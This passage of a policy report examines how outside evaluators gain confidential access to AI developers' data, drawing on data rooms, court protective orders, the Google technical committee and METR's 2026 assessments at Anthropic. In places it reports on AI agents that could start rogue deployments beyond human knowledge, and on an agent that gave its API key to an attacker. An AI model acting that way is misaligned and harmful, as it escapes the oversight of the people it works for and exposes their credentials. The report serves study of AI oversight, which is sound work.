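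A developer could therefore truthfully announce that it had opened all its training data to outsiders, knowing that they would see almost none of it. The tools evaluators have inside the workspace matter as much as the data they may look at. Evaluators need to be able to search the whole set, run their own classifiers on it, keep notes and have several people judge the same documents. The developer can allow all this and still forbid copying. An agreement should specify these tools along with the data, and perhaps require the developer to give evaluators more time if its system is slow.

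More than two years passed between the first request to GSK and the published reanalysis, long enough for an AI developer to replace a model several times.

Trade-secret rules don't cover patients' privacy, which a company can't waive as it can its own secrets, so the EMA treats personal data and commercial secrets separately. Companies justify their commercial redactions and also report how they have anonymised patients' data, including details that could identify someone indirectly as well as names. The *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data* also covers individual patients' data, which the agency planned to release in a second phase once it had worked out how to do so within data protection law. In 2025 its guidance was still about publishing reports, with a section on removing patient listings from them.

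Training data are harder to strip of personal details than trial records. A case report form has a known place for a patient's date of birth, while a scraped web page may mention someone's illness anywhere. The people described on such pages also never signed a consent form. Removing personal details before the evaluation could prevent the evaluator from checking, for example, whether the developer's filters had let medical records through. Evaluators would need a legal basis for seeing unredacted personal data, and would owe a duty of confidence to the people in the data.

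### Weights

Evaluators have to run a model, and often retrain it, so neither redaction nor a remote desktop is much use for weights. A study report still makes sense with some passages blacked out, but a model with some of its numbers removed no longer behaves like the original. A remote desktop could display the weights without letting anyone copy them, but reading billions of numbers wouldn't show a person whether the model would help to build a weapon.

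Outputs from an AI evaluation would also be harder to check before they leave the secure environment. A reviewer can quickly see that a table of average depression scores identifies no patient, but cannot interpret a file of activations from thousands of prompts by reading it, and that file could help a rival train an imitation of the model.

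## Court-ordered inspection of source code and AI training data

GSK agreed to open its patient records to the people who wanted to check them, but a judge can order a company in an American lawsuit to show its secrets to the lawyers and experts of the people suing it. This happens during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Under the *Patent Local Rules* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which govern patent cases in Silicon Valley, nobody can withhold evidence because it is confidential unless the judge allows it. Instead, the judge issues a protective order.

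### Source code under a protective order

Source code is the text of a program as its programmers wrote it. A lawsuit over software can turn on a few lines of it, but a rival with the whole text could copy the product. The same court's model order, *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, works roughly as follows:

1. A side that wants an expert to read the code names the expert and lists whom they have worked for in the past five years. Past and current employees of either side or its competitors can't serve. The owner may object to anyone else, but must then persuade the judge that the risk outweighs the need.
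2. The owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection, in a secure room, usually at its lawyers' office. The code must be searchable. The owner may watch the reviewers, but only to make sure that they don't copy anything.
3. Reviewers read on the screen and may ask for printouts of limited portions that they need for court papers. If the owner thinks they want too much, they have to justify the request.
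4. Where the order includes a patent bar, anyone who has read the secrets may not help to write patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends.

Judges settle the remaining details case by case. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 ruling that made reviewers use an encrypted computer supplied by Apple, even for their notes. The judge also banned mobile phones from the room, and Apple promised to provide a landline.

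The patent bar exists because someone who has read a competitor's code could amend a pending patent application to cover it, perhaps without meaning to. It is much narrower than a clean team's cooling-off period, since an expert can move straight to another case or return to a university. A federal appeals court held in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) that whoever asks for a patent bar must show that its scope and length match the risk. A similar bar for AI could stop evaluators from advising a rival on training methods for two years while letting them evaluate that rival's models, so it would shrink the supply of evaluators much less than a cooling-off period would.

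Courts have also used these orders in a product-safety dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Case Protective Order* (2011) set terms for reading Toyota's code in lawsuits over unintended acceleration. The software engineer Michael Barr and his team studied the throttle software for about 18 months in a guarded room in Maryland. In 2013 Barr told an Oklahoma jury that defects in the code could cause unintended acceleration. NASA engineers had found no electronic cause in 2011, but they had less time with the code. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages.

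Toyota disputed Barr's findings, and a verdict doesn't prove that he was right. Few outsiders could judge the findings, because his report of more than 800 pages stayed confidential and the public had only his testimony.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

Writers and newspapers are suing OpenAI for copying their work to train its models. In September 2024, a group of writers including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see that data. The writers' representatives could inspect it in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer cut off from the internet and other networks. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the two sides wrote the protocol and a magistrate judge adopted it.

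In the New York cases, the New York Times and the Daily News got two virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a larger computer). Their lawyers and hired experts spent more than 150 hours in the first three weeks of November using them to search the training sets for the newspapers' articles, according to Austin (2024).

The protective orders sort the newspapers' and OpenAI's secrets into several levels. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025) has one level for ordinary confidential material, one for material that only lawyers may see, and one for source code. The newspapers' cases have a separate order for source code, which the *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) also applies to another publisher's case.

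The two sides also argued about testing the model itself. OpenAI proposed to let the newspapers' expert send the model $15,000 worth of queries at retail prices, after which the newspapers would pay half price for any more. The newspapers said their expert needed about $800,000 worth. A developer that sets the price of queries can use that price to limit an evaluation, even if it refuses no requests.

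Searching training data for newspaper articles is easier than most of what an AI evaluator would want to do with it. The newspapers have the originals, so a program can look for long runs of identical words. An evaluator looking for hazardous biology has no original text to match, so they would have to use a classifier and check its results by hand, and would still miss some of the hazardous material.

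### The lost search results

On 14 November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results that the newspapers had stored on one of the two machines, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or the file names. The lawyers wrote that without these they couldn't use the results to show where OpenAI had used the copied articles, and would have to redo a week's work. They added that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

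OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. According to the updated version of *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*, the company's lawyers replied that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that making it removed the folder structure and some file names from one drive meant only for temporary storage. The lawyers saw no reason to think any files were lost. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) describes the argument before the judge as whether the evidence was gone or only reformatted, in which case the newspapers could run their searches again.

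Both accounts could be largely true. The training data survived, and the newspapers mainly lost time rather than evidence. But the newspapers had to rely on their opponent's engineers to store their work, repair it and explain what had gone wrong. A neutral administrator with a log of every change could have told the judge whose account was right, and a backup under the newspapers' control would have made the incident trivial. Losing a week is much worse for an evaluator with 20 working days than for lawyers in a case that lasts for years.

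OpenAI's control of the machines created a second problem. Engineers who can reconfigure a machine can usually read what is on it, and the newspapers' programs and results showed what their lawyers were looking for.

### From training data to chat logs

The dispute then moved to ChatGPT's outputs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes a growing tension between transparency and privacy in her orders.

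An order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* required OpenAI to draw two simple random samples from a month of American users' chat logs, so it could not pick favorable ones. Judge Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search the chats itself and produce only the relevant ones, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

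Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. The court put off deciding whether to sanction the company. AI evaluators might also want to compare a model's behaviour before and after a filter is added, since the earlier behaviour shows what the filter has to catch.

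In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case in California about song lyrics, a magistrate judge in 2025 ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts and replies. The right size for such a sample depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it appears in a share $p$ of chats, a random sample of $n$ chats estimates $p$ with a margin of error, relative to $p$ itself and at 95% confidence, of about

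$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{np}}$$

If a behaviour occurs in one chat in 100,000, a random sample of five million chats would contain about 50 examples and give a margin of error of 28%. Twenty million chats would contain about 200 examples and halve the margin to 14%. An evaluator could therefore use random logs to estimate how often a released model helps with something it should refuse, which is hard to learn from artificial tests. The logs would be less informative about what a determined attacker could get from the model, and useless for evaluating an unreleased model.

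One good reason for developers to dislike this route is that American courts presume that the public may read what the parties file. In July 2025 Judge Wang refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained proprietary information about its technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). Evaluators want a neutral person to decide what to publish, as the judge did here, but a developer that hopes to keep a training method secret would prefer that person to work in private.

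### The technical committee inside Google

A judge can also order inspections of a company after the trial. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in online search and search advertising. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to share some of its data and search results with competitors and creates a five-person technical committee to help the government check that Google complies.

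The US Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member, and a majority of those three chooses the other two. Google and the government can object to a candidate only by showing that the person lacks the expertise or has a conflict of interest, and the judge decides. Anyone who worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months, or who was an expert in the case, needs the judge's permission to join. Members and their staff can't work for Google or a competitor while they serve or for a year afterwards.

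The committee can, with reasonable notice, interview any employee, copy any document, enter any building and use any system that Google's own staff can use. Its members may "study, interrogate, and interact with" Google's source code and algorithms once they sign a further confidentiality agreement. They report to the government every three months at first, and immediately if they suspect a breach. They may not speak publicly about their work, and can share what they learn only with Google, the government and the court.

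Google pays for all this, and failing to pay promptly breaches the judgment. If it thinks a bill is too high, it must put the money in escrow and prove its case to the judge. This puts inspectors in a much better position than the newspapers were in when they argued over the price of queries.

On paper, these powers exceed anything an outside AI evaluator has had, but they took a long time to come into use. The judge appointed the first three members, Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, on 21 January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They didn't start work until 30 March, after more than two months of negotiation over their contracts, their confidentiality duties and Google's promise to cover legal claims against them.

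The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) records that Google sent its first draft of the source-code agreement on 14 April and that nobody had signed one by 4 May. The committee had also asked Google on 2 April how its secrets should be protected, and was still waiting for an answer. The report is the government's account of its opponent, but it includes some quicker responses, such as Google starting to produce licensing documents four days after the committee demanded them.

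The fourth and fifth members are the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

Competitors send the committee complaints and business plans, and Google soon asked for automatic access to everything from outside companies that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. In an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta limited automatic access to material that the committee had relied on, because competitors might otherwise stop talking to it, though Google can still ask for more. An AI evaluator who receives warnings from a developer's employees or customers would need a similar rule, so that the developer could answer the findings without learning who had complained.

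The ban on later employment also caused trouble. The judgment counts any company offering generative AI in the United States as a competitor, and members asked which companies the ban covered. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed a list that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. People leaving the committee could ask the judge for an exception, but would have to justify it.

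This rule is strict, but long terms make it practical. The first three members serve for three years. If a twelve-month bar followed each assignment, filling 30 places would require 40 people on three-year assignments or 120 on four-month assignments, by the formula used earlier for clean teams. But someone who spends three years inside one company may come to share its point of view.

The committee spent much of 2026 forming a legal entity, hiring staff and arranging secure computers. In August the parties were still negotiating legal protection for its employees. Judge Mehta had expected this setup to take one year of the judgment's six-year term. In May the government expected competitors to start receiving data in late autumn at the earliest. By late October Google had told the court that the government's proposals went beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ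 Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have appealed, and Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the likely time for the hearing.

### Microsoft's earlier committee

The Google committee is modelled on one that oversaw Microsoft after the government's antitrust case against it over Windows.

| | Microsoft | Google |
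|---|---|---|
| Members | Three: one chosen by the government side, one by Microsoft, one by those two | Five: one each chosen by the Justice Department, the Colorado group and Google, two by those three |
| Work for the company or a competitor beforehand | None in the previous year | None in the previous six months |
| The same afterwards | None for two years | None for one year |
| Access to code | Source code | Source code and algorithms |
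| Length of the judgment | 2002 to 2011, after extensions | Six years |

*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the Microsoft committee's success to its presence at the company, its interviews with staff, its access to source code and its own product tests. Some contributors have an interest in a strong Google committee (one works for the search company DuckDuckGo), but the history supports their claim that testing contributed to the Microsoft committee's success.

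Microsoft had to tell competitors how Windows computers communicate with servers, so that their servers could work with Windows too. It produced thousands of pages of technical documents. The committee's engineers tested them by trying to write working software from the documents alone, and found so many gaps that in 2006, four years after the judgment, Microsoft agreed to start again. The two sides were still filing compliance reports that year, including the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006).

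An evaluator could check a developer's safety documents in much the same way. If a developer describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, outsiders could try to follow the description without help and see whether they get the same result. Just reading the documents would not have shown the committee that a competitor couldn't use them.

The Microsoft judgment also barred the government from using the committee's findings as evidence in court. This probably made the company's engineers more willing to talk, but it meant the government would have had to prove any breach again with other evidence.

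### Whether AI evaluators could use the courts' methods

Judges can stop a company from deleting evidence, make it draw a random sample and fine it for disobeying, and no contract gives an evaluator these powers. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about why it had deleted two sets of books that authors say came from a pirate library. OpenAI contested the order. Without some similar power, an evaluator inspecting training data can't be sure that the developer hasn't already removed the worst of it.

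A court orders inspection only after somebody sues, however. The New York Times could sue OpenAI because it owned the articles, but after filing in December 2023 it waited most of a year before it could search the training data on OpenAI's machines. People whom a future model might harm have no grounds to sue yet. Barr inspected Toyota's code only after drivers had crashed, and waiting for harm to occur would be too late for the dangers that worry AI evaluators most.

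Protective orders also bar inspectors from using what they learn outside the lawsuit. If an expert searching for newspaper articles had come across instructions for making a pathogen, the order would have provided no obvious way to warn a health agency. The Google committee can tell the Justice Department what it finds, but its job is to check compliance with one judgment about search. An agreement on AI evaluation would need an explicit exception allowing evaluators to report serious dangers to a named authority.

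The Google committee's design doesn't require a lawsuit, however. A developer and a government could agree in advance on a standing group of inspectors, choose them in the same way and limit objections to real conflicts of interest, so that the developer couldn't veto its critics. They could also settle the confidentiality and source-code agreements before any inspection became urgent. Otherwise, a delay as long as the months Google's inspectors spent on paperwork would use up most of the time between one model and the next.

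That would still leave the inspected company running the machines, as OpenAI did and Google does. This matters less for source code, because reviewers mostly read and the owner can't learn much from watching them. Evaluators who search training data or test a model leave programs, questions and results on the developer's computers. The developer could control what leaves the workspace while the evaluators keep their own backups, and a rule could require both sides to approve any change to the machines. These measures would have protected the newspapers' search results, but an administrator could still read an evaluator's tests while they run, unless the hardware prevents it.

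## METR's assessments inside Anthropic and other developers

AI developers voluntarily let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine their internal records in 2026. Unlike the technical committee at Google, METR therefore could not go to a judge if a company obstructed it, and it had to negotiate what it could see and publish.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents in their own work. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May, describes the procedure:

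1. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast it was making progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each developer.
3. Each developer decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but they had no right to approve the text.

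METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The developers therefore controlled which facts METR could publish, but not what it concluded. This was better than METR's earlier agreements, some of which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. But a developer can weaken a conclusion by removing the evidence for it. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective call.

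A developer could also withdraw before approving the release of any facts, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgment calls and the design of the exercise, including the option to withdraw silently. It had set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It had left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but avoiding comparisons deprives readers such as governments and large customers of useful information about which developer monitored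 its agents worst.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. That is more than 50 working days, well above Charnock and colleagues' minimum of 20. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

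According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data covered several stages of training, the computing power used for each, unreleased models' scores and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Much of this was the kind of know-how a rival would most like to have.

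Nine weeks into the assessment, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic had recently promised stronger outside assessment, both on its own and in a White House accord. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, though EconoTimes reported that the company could still require some redactions.

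Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but let it use models free of charge, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, and METR disclosed this. Merger clean teams have no rule for this situation because they are designed to keep people from taking secrets to a competitor, not to deal with an evaluator who hopes to be hired by the company under evaluation. The ban on working for Google during service on its technical committee and for a year afterwards would be a better model.

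METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so no finding was suppressed, but the public lost the chance to learn whether METR would have found anything. Brundage and colleagues' adverse inference might have applied here. METR only disclosed what had happened, which is still better than the undisclosed withdrawal it had allowed in the spring.

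### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

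$$k = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

| Estimate | Factor $k$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index with other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | |

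METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the best models, so they measure recent progress less well.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

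Some of this would have been hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but the scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Even well-informed people seem to have learned something from the access. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

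Short accounts of the finding left out most of the uncertainty. In its opening summary, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's findings, but METR kept the right to say that it had been redacted and whether the findings depended significantly on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic told METR it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

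METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can compare METR's overall figure of about two with the published index, which gives nearly the same number. They will find it much harder to judge whether acceleration will continue, which may matter more to a government deciding whether to intervene. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but he notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

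Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Publishing the redacted evidence therefore might not settle the matter.

Anthropic had redacted far less from METR's earlier reviews, even when it had more power to do so.

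| METR's work | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could withhold its own non-public facts, but not approve the report | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | Could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
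| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they worked under older terms and had only Anthropic's internal risk report to read. They saw little confidential material, so Anthropic had little to redact. An evaluator with deeper access will probably face more redactions, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer is.

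### The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

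The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's omission resembles those in drug companies' press releases about FDA refusals, but it was milder than most of them. The public found out within about three months because an outsider had read both versions. The comparison seems to have contained little that Anthropic needed to keep secret, since Anthropic could have redacted it from METR's review.

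METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so the public wording concerned a close judgment.

In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One weakness was an internal survey with too little detail and too small a sample to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that summer, which is some evidence that public criticism doesn't automatically end an evaluator's access.

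### How METR protects developers' secrets

METR's security matters to every developer it works with, because a leak could expose several of them at once. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only one project group may see. Document and chat channel names include the level, so nobody has to remember it.

At METR, each unreleased model gets an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and staff refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the people evaluating a model can run it or read its answers. They use a secret copy of METR's analysis software that other staff can't open. These separate groups do much the same job as the several clean teams in Intertek's agreement with EQT.

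New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as revealing a client in the title of a calendar entry or betting on a prediction market with inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can be a mistake, since it helps a listener work out by elimination which models METR can access.

These rules work well against gossip and careless talk, but attackers who targeted METR's computers came closer to breaching confidentiality. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year.

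In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the AI-written application disabled its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, a code that lets a program use a developer's models, and the agent supplied it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this figure is the credits' commercial value, not a cash loss, because a developer had donated them. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses models heavily and it had no bill to pay.

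In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had put some sensitive data in it by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached any private data.

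METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public services away from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. It is reassuring that METR published the details, though it first showed the account to several developers and made small changes to the wording.

The May incident shows the limits of dividing staff into groups, since nobody had to break a confidentiality rule for sensitive data to end up in the wrong database. It also supports keeping the most valuable secrets on the developer's equipment. Anthropic could watch what the evaluators did under that arrangement, but this mattered less for a study of company records than it would for secret tests. It may do more harm to interviews, because employees might speak less freely if they think their employer can read the notes.

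### Negotiations over publication and rivals

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". In private, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that publications would reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would take know-how to rivals.

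The Reuters report appeared on 13 October, two days before Anthropic announced METR's new access, and described talks that were changing quickly, so it doesn't show that either company broke its public promise. METR's final terms at Anthropic let it publish its highest-level conclusions freely, which fits a narrow reading of "without editorial control". But a company that can remove most of the best evidence still has a lot of control over whether readers find those conclusions convincing.

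One proposal was to have a developer's employees watch the evaluators work. These observers' only job should be to prevent copying, as it is when source code is inspected in American lawsuits. They should also stay out of interviews, because an employee might want to describe a problem that managers had ignored.

Another proposal would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This is much milder than the twelve-month bars in merger agreements, because evaluators wouldn't have to wait between assignments. If the rule applied only to individuals, METR could comply by giving each developer a different team, as it already does for sensitive projects. If it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't embed teams at two developers at once, and an industry-wide study like the Frontier Risk Report would be harder to repeat with embedded staff.

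Reuters also quoted someone familiar with past dealings who said that important trade secrets can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The overlap was unusually large in the assessment of Anthropic's research speed, because evaluators can't judge how fast research is advancing without examining what the researchers have discovered. A study of whether a safety filter works, by contrast, can often leave out how the developer trained the model.

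### The case for publishing the evidence

Shortly before these talks became public, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that developers' safety claims are often too vague for an auditor to confirm or disprove. She therefore thinks outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

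She gives three reasons. Developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, since private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry need the same evidence to take part in setting standards, and they gain less from rapid progress than company employees do. Finally, published evidence lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to choose a friendly evaluator.

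Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and she is content for readers to trust that an evaluator isn't lying. But she thinks readers should, as far as possible, not have to trust the evaluator's judgment on difficult scientific questions. METR's assessment of Anthropic falls short of this standard because the missing evidence was open to several interpretations and readers have only METR's interpretation of it.

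Anthropic also defends confidentiality partly on safety grounds, saying that some of its information could help malicious users. It says other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A report on dangerously fast progress would add to the danger if it showed competitors how to go faster. Deeper access with more redactions may be better than shallow access with none. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened without them.

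The two positions conflict more over research speed than over safety methods. Cotra mostly wants developers to copy each other's ways of training and monitoring models safely, whereas Anthropic said it made the cuts to avoid accelerating competitors. An evaluator could publish quite a lot about a monitoring system without helping anyone build a more capable model. But competitors might learn from even a bare number on algorithmic progress how much they could gain from ideas they haven't found yet.

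Some changes would reduce what the public has to take on trust. A second evaluator could read the same private evidence and write its own conclusions without seeing METR's, which would at least show readers whether the two teams agreed. Anthropic could publish some redacted figures after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. METR could give a fuller version of its assessment to a public authority, much as economists do in the European Commission's data rooms. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the complete assessment.

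### METR as a clean team

METR's staff, like members of a clean team, entered with the owner's consent, saw secrets a competitor would want and passed on an edited account. The arrangements differ mostly in who controls that account and what happens when the two sides disagree.

| | Clean team in a merger | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can withhold information | Either company | Anthropic |
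| Who checks reports before release | Outside lawyers for the side receiving the information | Anthropic, which owns the information |
| What happens to a finding nobody can edit into a safe form | It stays within the team | It stays unpublished, but METR can reveal that it exists and whether its conclusions depend on it |
| What the recipient can do if it learns too little | Offer less or abandon the purchase | Criticise the developer in public |

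METR's right to disclose important redactions is an improvement on merger practice. It lets METR tell readers that evidence is missing. Without it, readers might have taken the published index for the main basis of METR's conclusions. However, the right doesn't restore the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny.

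Critics think this dependence disqualifies METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for an accountant. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

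METR's record in 2026 is better than this criticism would predict, since it publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning in May and again in November. It also depends less on the companies for money than many auditors do. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could end METR's access, which money can't replace. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

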